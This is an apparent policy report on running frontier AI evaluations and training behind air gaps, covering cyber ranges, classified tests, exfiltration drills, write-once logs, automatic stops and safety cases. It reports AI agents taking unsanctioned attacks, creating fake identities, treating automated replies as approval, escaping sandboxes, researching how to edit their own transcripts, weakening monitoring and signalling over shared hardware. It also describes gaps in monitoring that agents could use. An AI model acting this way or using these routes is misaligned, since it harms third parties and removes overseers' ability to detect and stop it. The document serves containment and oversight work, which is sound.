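The order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the developer's model but does not specify where the model runs. The benchmark's questions are classified, so an agency cannot send them to a company's ordinary servers, where the logs would keep a copy. Either the model has to move to a classified system, or cleared staff have to run the benchmark in accredited rooms at the company.

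An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but not to create a difficult new one. A developer that wants a thorough assessment should ask for it while the model is still in training.

### Freezing a version and admitting the testers

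To freeze a version, the developer copies a checkpoint, records its hash and stores the copy where the training team cannot alter it. The developer also has to freeze the surrounding system, including the system prompt, tools, filters and monitors, because a change to any of these can alter the results. Testers need at least two versions of the model, one with every safeguard on, as the developer intends to release it, and one with its refusals removed so that they can measure its knowledge.

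Isolation makes the freeze easier to trust. Only signed code can access the weights inside an enclave, and the testers can recompute the hash at the end to confirm that they examined the same model throughout. The version without refusals would be more dangerous than the release version if it leaked, so it should never leave the enclave, and the developer should delete it after the tests.

Developers often keep improving a model while others test it. UK AISI, for example, reports that it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The developer and the testers should agree in advance which later changes require new tests. After a small adjustment to the filters, they might repeat only the safeguard tests. After another round of reinforcement learning, they should rerun all the tests, because the training can change the model's abilities and behaviour.

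Outside evaluators have often had limited access, little technical information and too little time. An air-gapped site can give them more access and information than most developers would allow over a network, because they cannot leave with the weights. They could study the model's internal activity, fine-tune a copy to bring out hidden abilities and read its training records.

Testing behind the boundary takes a lot of practical work, however, because every tester needs vetting and all their software has to pass the site's inbound screening. Testers should send in their tools at least a month early and rehearse with an older model. UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect, is open source, so a site could keep an approved copy ready for every visiting team.

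Classified tests require protecting the government's questions from the developer's staff, as well as the developer's weights from the government's staff. The company could take the model to a government site, as OpenAI did when it carried o3's weights to Los Alamos, but that creates another copy of the weights to guard. The agency could instead bring the questions to the developer, but it would need rooms that a government official has accredited, whereas the SL5 draft lets a company approve its own.

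Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so a classified test need not make the original model classified. The testers can load a copy, run the test, and destroy the drives and logs. If they fine-tune the copy on classified material, that copy has to stay on the classified side.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

Hacking has the most developed tests of any capability. UK AISI starts with 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks in the advanced set and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

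Short tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and no deliberately planted way in. The agent must gain administrator control of the research network. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help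 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes UK AISI as saying that it ran all these tests with the internet off. This is good evidence that an isolated site could host even the most demanding cyber tests, because the models had all the tools and information they needed inside the range.

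A misconfigured router in the range gave the models access to internal systems from the start, which UK AISI had not planned. The mistake did no harm outside the simulation, but a similar one could have worse consequences if a developer built the range on its site's main network. A developer should put the range on separate servers and switches, with one monitored link to carry the model's commands.

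That link needs some capacity. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if all of them had to leave the Weight Enclave, at 4 bytes each, the run would average about 5 kilobytes a second. A link limited to 100 kilobytes a second could support about 19 such runs at once. The real number would be higher, because some of those tokens are text the model reads, which doesn't have to leave the enclave.

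Several other features made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and its software lacked the latest patches. UK AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well on nested virtual machines. A site with spare servers could run Windows directly on the hardware and leave those protections on. Copying the outside cloud services that most companies depend on would be harder. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

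The results could also understate what the models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes UK AISI's statement that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes agents' measured ability. An isolated site needs to reserve enough chips for long runs, or it may approve a model that could do much more when run by a well-funded attacker.

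A private company, Irregular, tests models on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved on an earlier one at three levels of difficulty in these tests but solved none of the hardest challenges. An air-gapped site could buy the same products and carry them in. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in one of them, the testers have to get a warning out to the manufacturer quickly. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could receive such warnings.

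Biological and chemical testing usually begins with questions from specialists and multi-step planning tasks. Behind an air gap, testers can ask questions too dangerous to publish of a model that will not refuse them. They can also test some research skills entirely offline. In October 2026, UK AISI examined whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, a task that needs papers and computers but no laboratory.

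Measuring how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory is much harder. Such a study needs dozens of volunteers, some with the model and some without, and few of them could pass the vetting for a secure site. Testers could run the study later with the safeguarded version, or use an older model outside the boundary. Either choice leaves uncertainty about what the new model could do without its safeguards.

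Testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge has to involve a government, since much of that knowledge is classified. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers can bring national security expertise that others lack. From 2024 the NNSA tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for knowledge that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not see the classified details, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations. The same method would work for other secret tests, because a developer can often fix a safeguard without knowing which question got past it.

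### Examining behaviour and safeguards

Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has the chance to cheat, sabotage work or exceed its instructions. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model may pass a hacking test by finding the answer key, so testers have to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

Isolation lets testers give the model more freedom. They can leave passwords within its reach or connect a test network to a simulated outside world, and if the model misbehaves, it can reach only other test machines. They can also test it on real company work, such as copies of past programming tasks, without exposing the company's code outside the boundary.

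Safeguard tests need the version of the model that the company plans to release. Testers try to make it answer dangerous questions, then check whether the filters and monitors catch the attempts. UK AISI has a team that tests frontier companies' internal monitors this way. The results can differ greatly from those of the capability tests, because a model that knows a great deal about pathogens may still have good safeguards.

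An isolated site might have room for only 20 testers, while thousands of people with different ideas will try to get around the safeguards after release. Automated attacks can make up some of the difference. In February 2026, UK AISI described a technique that automatically generates ways past the strongest AI defences. A site could run such tools continuously without an outside connection, but the developer should still expect members of the public to find new ways around the safeguards.

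### Simulated and live tests compared

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

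In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used these messages. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

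UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape from the sandbox to get online. The access was meant to let them download tools and to give them the same resources as a human attacker. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the network, and he considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. A stored collection of tools would have met most of the need without the risk of internet access.

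UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring of evaluations and revised their design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of the work. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC had warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

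UK AISI's next major behaviour test, run before GPT-6 Astra's release, used a simulated internet. The model was given a security exercise surrounded by imitation developers and software projects that were outside the exercise's scope. It completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model still did so occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

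GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. A developer could fix this problem before release by requiring a named person to approve such requests.

The simulation is a strong argument for testing behind a boundary. It reproduced the kind of behaviour UK AISI had seen on the live internet, including fake identities and malicious contributions to software, without involving real people. It also revealed differences between three models that might otherwise have looked similar.

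The two sets of results cannot show how accurately a simulation predicts the rate of bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its instructions in 1 of 35 live runs, or 2.9 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be from well under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. The live figure also counts any unsanctioned action, while the simulated figure of 6.3 per cent counts only completed supply-chain attacks. A developer should use a simulation to compare models and find faults, not to forecast the rate of bad behaviour.

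A simulation is also better at finding problems that somebody has already thought of. UK AISI acknowledged that past incidents had helped it assess GPT-6 Astra and that spotting entirely new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem. In July, the agents did things the testers had not expected, partly because the real internet offered possibilities nobody had built into the test. A sealed site could bring in new teams to design its simulated world, or let other models play the people in it, but the simulation would still contain fewer surprises than the internet.

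Testing an unreleased model on the live internet with its safeguards off is a poor way to make up for this, because it puts strangers at risk. The first live tests should come after the model has passed the sealed tests, and its safeguards should be on.

### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The signs can be small. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was, but the agent still identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

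An air gap might reveal to a model that it is being tested if the model normally browses the web. It would not be unusual for a model trained offline, as OpenAI's now are. Developers could make the air gap a weaker clue by using the same stored copy of the web and the same software in training, testing and some internal work.

Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In a test by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website that it believed was part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Testers therefore should not excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation was fake, since it may one day think the same about a hospital's computers.

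A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. UK AISI has tried ten detection methods in an exercise where testers had to identify which models were sandbagging. Testers with access to the weights can look for signs inside the model, or train a copy on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps. An air-gapped site can allow both more safely than a connected one. Neither method is certain to work, so good behaviour in a test should be treated as weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

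### Deciding and exporting the findings

The developer and testers should write down the pass marks before the tests begin. Otherwise a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result. In the United States the developer makes the final decision, because Executive Order 14409 creates no power to block a release. A board committee like the one in the White House accord could at least require managers to answer the testers' objections in writing.

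If a model misbehaves in none of *n* runs, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. After 122 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent. To show that it is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs. If each run cost as much and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, those 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days with 100 runs at a time, which fits within the order's 30 days.

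The report that leaves the site should give the hash of the tested version, the pass marks, the number of runs, the results and any faults in the tests. The full transcripts, the classified questions and details of unpatched software flaws should stay inside. A reviewer outside the development team can remove sensitive material, but the testers should then confirm that the edited report still gives a fair account.

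Outsiders have good reason to distrust such a report. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) granted that few people would object to the order's cyber-defence measures in isolation, but criticised its lack of openness. UK AISI disclosed the faulty router in Zero Energy, so readers could take it into account when judging the results. If a classified benchmark had a similar fault, the NSA might put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and no independent expert could notice.

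Independent teams can check one another's work without making everything public. For example, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and two governments have less reason than one to hide the same mistake. Testers can also publish questions once they have replaced them, and show the full results to legislators with security clearance. People without that access should trust a secret passing result less than one that several teams have reproduced.

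### Widening release, and what follows a failure

Passing the sealed tests justifies a limited release. The developer can then widen access in stages and look for problems the tests missed.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Reasonable conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff and testers inside the boundary | The agreed tests are complete and no serious finding is open |
| 2 | Government teams and a few trusted partners | Partners have had time to repair the flaws it finds; several weeks pass without a serious incident |
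| 3 | Selected customers, with safeguards on and access only to approved websites | The safeguards withstand sustained attack; staff stop dangerous activity in time |
| 4 | The public, with wider web access | The developer keeps monitoring and repeats the tests after major changes |

The second stage resembles the framework in Executive Order 14409, in which the developer and the government choose the first partners together. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners at launch. Early access is most useful to people who defend hospitals, banks and power networks, because they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

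Stages two to four take the model out of the air-gapped site or connect something to that site, so the developer should decide before stage two whether the servers that will run the model are secure enough. During these stages, the developer can still withdraw a customer's access within minutes. Publishing the weights would skip the stages, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. An open release needs to meet a much higher standard, including tests of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

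The right response to a failure depends on what failed. If a model scores high for dangerous knowledge, it needs stronger safeguards, and the developer can still release it if those safeguards pass their own tests. Weak filters are usually the easiest to fix. Bad behaviour is harder to fix, because training the model on the test that revealed the behaviour may teach the model to recognise that test instead of behaving better. In October, three months after the incident, UK AISI was still studying why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

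Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten slightly different versions has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Testers should keep some tests secret from the developer, limit the number of attempts and report every failure along with the final pass.

If the fault persists, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the model's access to certain tools or abandon the release. The failed model is unsuitable for internal work, so the developer should store its weights offline for research under two-person control, or destroy them. It should also tell the government and other developers what kind of failure it found, because those developers' next models may have the same one.

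## Checking that the isolation holds

The people who built the air gap around a dangerous model are badly placed to judge it. Someone else should inspect it before the first run, after every change to the network and at unannounced times in between, looking for routes that the builders overlooked or forgot. Earlier failures of isolated networks are a good guide to where to look.

### How isolated networks have failed

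Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, changed the machines' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Parts of it carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. The plant did not strictly control the drives and laptops that people brought in. It also had no separate way to measure the centrifuges, so the operators had to rely on computers that the worm had already taken over. A small Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had spread far beyond Natanz.

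In 2008 a worm called agent.btz infected both unclassified and classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later wrote that it started when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. Windows computers at the time would often run a program from a drive as soon as someone inserted it, and the military lacked a simple control to prevent this. NSA analysts found the worm when they noticed a program inside the classified network trying to contact its makers. The Pentagon then banned removable drives for more than a year.

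Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, used his system administrator privileges to copy a very large number of secret documents without needing anyone else's approval. Newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, and within weeks the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators. Reuters later reported that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the agency's newest leak-detection software.

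Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, started posting classified material to a small online chat group in 2022. He typed out text at first and later photographed printed pages at home. An Air Force investigation found that nobody monitored printing during his night shifts, and that supervisors who caught him looking at intelligence he did not need did not fully report it. The leak came to light in April 2023, after members of the group shared the photographs on larger sites.

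Only the 2008 infection was found by people monitoring the network. A site with no alarms on record may therefore have a good boundary or poor alarms, and an inspector has to find out which. Snowden and Teixeira got their material out without a network link, so an inspection that covers only cables would have missed both.

### Listing and tracing every connection

The inspector should start by comparing two lists of the connections that cross the site's boundary. The site's engineers draw up one from their plans and purchase records. The inspector's team makes the other by walking both sides of the boundary and following every cable, pipe and duct that passes through it. If an item appears on only one list, the site has to explain it before any training run begins. Where an encrypted cable joins two sites, the boundary surrounds both, and the inspector has to visit both.

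Forgotten links are often in the building's own systems. Cooling controls, power meters, fire alarms and door readers may all send data to outside suppliers. Many servers also contain a small management computer that has its own network port and stays on when the server is off. A satellite receiver that supplies the exact time is a radio link, even though it only receives.

The inspector next checks indirect routes, such as the name-lookup service that OpenAI's agent used on 20 September. The inspector can draw a map with an arrow from each machine to everything it can send data to, then have a computer search for paths from the agents' sandboxes to the outside. At a strictly air-gapped site, every such path includes a person who carries something across, so a site with a path made up entirely of machines has some other kind of isolation.

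Staff check the map of declared links with a disconnection test, in which they unplug every one of those links at once for an hour during a training run. If someone at head office can still see the run's progress, there is a link that nobody declared. If the run stops, it depends on something outside the isolated system.

Opening equipment is slower, so the inspector usually has to take a sample, which is much more likely to reveal widespread carelessness than sabotage of a single machine. Suppose a site has 20,000 servers and 1 per cent of them contain a forgotten wireless card. Opening 300 servers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one card. If a spy has altered only one server, the same sample has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Radio receivers left in place for several weeks can cover every server, although they detect a transmitter only while it is transmitting.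 Researchers have shown that unconnected computers can sometimes exchange signals, so the inspector should also check the distance and shielding between protected machines and ordinary ones.

### Trying to get data out

The draft SL5 standard leaves the design of exfiltration tests to the company. A safe test uses a dummy file with the size and format of the weights but random contents, so nothing valuable leaves if the testers succeed. The testers should also try to exfiltrate a dummy encryption key, which is small enough to get through a bandwidth limit that would hold back the weights.

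Testers should play the people and programs that might try to steal data from the site. One has an ordinary researcher's permissions, another has an administrator's, a third poses as a visiting repair technician, and a model fills the role of an AI agent. They try to get data out through drives, printers, broken parts and test reports as well as the network link. The inspector records how much data left the site, when the first alarm sounded, when somebody acted on it and whether the records show what happened. If nobody stops a theft, it counts as a failure even if it set off an alarm.

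The inspector can check the bandwidth limit separately by counting outgoing data on both sides of the link. If the site's counter shows 40 gigabytes in a month and an independent counter outside shows 55, someone has to explain the other 15.

A failed theft shows only that these testers did not find a way in the time they had. Five people working for a month provide five person-months of labour, while the strongest attacker on RAND's scale could spend thousands of person-years on one operation. The site can partly make up for this difference by giving the testers its plans, source code and passwords, which a real attacker would have to steal first.

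### Alarms that stop a run

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a strong argument against letting whoever is on call decide whether to stop an evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended.

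OpenAI later replayed the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. An inspector can ask for a replay like this with little effort. But it is a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew what the agents had done. It also measures only detection, and the June alert had come in time too.

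It is safer to stop the run automatically and let people decide whether to restart it. The run can be set to continue only while it receives a regular signal from the monitor, so an agent that disabled the monitor would also halt its own run. The inspector tests this by unplugging the monitor, and by staging a harmless escape at three in the morning on a public holiday without warning the staff. The inspector records the time until the last affected machine stops, and the automatic stop has failed if a person had to do anything before then.

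Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt a harmless run, so managers may want to switch them off. But one-hour false alarms every week would take about five years to add up to OpenAI's 11-day pause after the September escape.

### Records that the model cannot alter

Investigations depend on reliable records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents in the July incident had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions. OpenAI has since recommended write-once storage, which accepts new records but prevents changes to old ones, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

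At an air-gapped site, the records should go over a one-way link to a separate machine that no model can use. If the machine numbers each record, a deleted one leaves a visible gap. It can also compute a hash of each day's records together with the previous day's hash, so a change to any old record alters every later hash. The inspector takes away a copy of the latest hash and, on the next visit, compares it with the machine's hash for the same day. During a visit, the inspector can ask an administrator to try to delete an old record. The inspector can then pick a few runs and compare the agents' transcripts with what the network switches recorded at the same time.

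It is harder to check that an inspector has been given complete records than that the records are accurate. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July, then went back twice in August. On the last visit, OpenAI gave it a fuller set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps in the earlier data. Before the first visit, an inspector should therefore agree with the lab on a right to return.

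### What OpenAI's red-team exercise found

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI described the most extensive public test of a containment system for frontier training. It had assembled teams of agents from its most capable models and told them to attack isolated copies of its research infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* lists the agents' three objectives:

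- reach the live internet;
- cross an internal security boundary;
- communicate with agents that they were supposed to be isolated from.

OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, which an outside attacker would lack. In some tests it also assumed that the inner defences had already failed, so the agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors and in full control of the physical server, and had to find a way to the internet.

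The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion is about what GPT-6.2 Astra would use in 2,700 typical runs on the Zero Energy cyber range, or roughly $460,000 at the same cost per run. Frontier developers can afford this, but few outside inspectors could pay for it themselves.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. They combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines, and moved between systems. They also exchanged made-up secrets through shared hardware, without any network connection. In most of the tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to these channels or given them a method, and most of the channels were slow. The tests show that agents can communicate this way when told to, but not how often they would try it unprompted. OpenAI has added a check to its monitoring for agents that try to coordinate. A site could also run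 tasks that must stay separate on separate machines, though this would use its servers less efficiently.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's main conclusion, that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This claim doesn't cover routes that were difficult to use, or easy to use but visible to the monitors. Diario TI reports that agents did reach the internet through internal services that had kept limited outside connections. In September, an escape continued for hours even though OpenAI's monitors detected it within minutes, so an inspector should ask for routes that its monitors can see as well as hidden ones.

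Attacking a copy is much safer than attacking the live cluster, but a copy might not reproduce the live cluster's mistakes. Misconfigurations caused the September escape and Anthropic's intrusions, and a freshly built copy may have the correct setting where the live cluster has the wrong one. The site should compare the two automatically and repeat the harmless parts of the exercise on the live cluster.

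A full air gap would have closed the routes through connected services, but it would not have prevented the escapes from virtual machines or the communication over shared hardware, because these all took place inside the boundary.

### What outside reviewers verified

Outsiders can confirm some of the flaws that the agents found, but this cannot show that OpenAI's containment works as a whole. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression library in widely used software such as Node.js. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October, and researchers at the security company Imperva reported the next day that they had exploited the flaw, according to Diario TI. Another fix dates from February 2026, and its public notice says the flaw is not known to expose the physical server.

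The closest outside review examined OpenAI's internal monitoring rather than its isolation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before the offline training and the autumn exercise. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents. They also estimated that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, the system could monitor only 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic, however good its detectors were.

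OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers did not check the fixes. An inspector should treat a reported fix as unverified until someone has repeated the original attack and seen it fail.

### Safety cases for training

Inspection results need to inform the decision whether to train. Operators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power often use a safety case to make similar decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part instead of giving a general opinion.

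OpenAI applied the idea to training in its guidelines of 28 September 2026. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express groups the proposed safeguards under alignment, containment and monitoring:

- For alignment, developers should make sure that training does not reward cheating, and track how often a model recognises that it is in a test. The automatic graders that set rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model could learn to write reasoning that pleases them.
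- For containment, developers should attack their own sandboxes, infrastructure and connected services, using checkpoints from the training run itself. That matters because the model at the end of a run may be much better at escaping than the one at the start.
- For monitoring, developers should tune detectors to miss as little as possible, even if this produces more false alarms, and a serious alert should both page someone and pause the run automatically.

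An air-gapped reinforcement learning run could use a short version with four claims. The evidence would come largely from the inspections described above.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No route leads from an agent to an outside network | Both lists of connections agree; nothing gets out in the disconnection test | Any path made up only of machines |
| A run stops soon after an agent leaves its sandbox | Unannounced drills at different hours | A drill in which a person had to stop the run |
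| The records show what every agent did | Transcripts match the network's own records | A missing number or a changed hash |
| Training does not reward attempts to escape | Reviewers read a sample of rewarded attempts | A rewarded attempt that broke a rule |

Barriers back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. If the same administrator account controls both, one stolen password can defeat both, and the combined rate is much closer to one in 100. The inspector should look for shared accounts, software and power supplies before accepting that a site has several independent barriers.

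Several groups, all internal to OpenAI, can stop a run or hold it back. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause any activity they cannot quickly clear. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The safety case would be stronger if an embedded outside evaluator had the same power to stop a run, anyone on shift could use the stop button without permission, and two people had to approve a restart.

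The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use. In early October, two OpenAI agents in internal use weakened the company's monitoring. At a site built to the draft SL5 design, training and internal use share a network, so a safety case for one has to cover the other.

### What an auditor could confirm at a secret site

Even if a developer or government wants to keep a site's location, layout and research secret, an auditor with the right clearances could confirm that the declared links match the real ones, that the drills stopped the run and that the record hashes match those from the last visit. A visit cannot prove that every chip is free of hidden components, that nobody keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere or that the site will be the same next week. Numbered seals on cabinets and unused ports would show whether someone had opened them between visits.

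Each party has reason to distrust the other's measuring instruments, because an auditor's radio receiver could carry secrets out and the site's receiver might be rigged. The auditor can bring several identical receivers and let the site choose some to take apart. The auditor then uses one of the others and leaves it at the site.

The terms of the visit affect how much outsiders can trust the result. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that during the monitoring review, METR and Redwood were escorted and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms for its report on the July incident, where it could state that OpenAI had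 redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. It also took no payment for that work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

An auditor of a secret site should ask for the right to make the same statement. The public version can omit the location and technical details, but it should give the dates, the result of each check, the areas the auditor was not allowed to enter, and whether the site's operator removed anything that would change the conclusion.

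### A worked checklist

Suppose an operator describes its training site as air-gapped, and an inspector spends a day there.

| Check | At a real air gap | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every cable that crosses the boundary | No network cable leaves | One fibre runs to an office across town, outside the boundary |
| Ask what stops traffic to the internet | There is no link to carry it | A firewall rule |
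| Ask an administrator to open a route from the keyboard | Impossible without new equipment | It takes about a minute |
| Contact every service available to an agent | Every reply comes from inside | The clock service gets its time from the internet |
| Open a sample of servers | No wireless cards | Wireless cards, switched off in software |
| Watch a file arrive | A person carries in a checked drive | A program copies new files over every night |
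| Unplug the declared links | Training and monitoring continue | Training continues, but the alarms stop reaching anyone |

This site has a blocked connection, not an air gap. To create an air gap, the operator would have to remove the fibre and the wireless cards, install its own clock, bring the monitoring staff inside and have people carry the nightly files. If the site cannot work without the fibre, the operator should call it a private network, and the inspector should also examine the office at the other end of the fibre.
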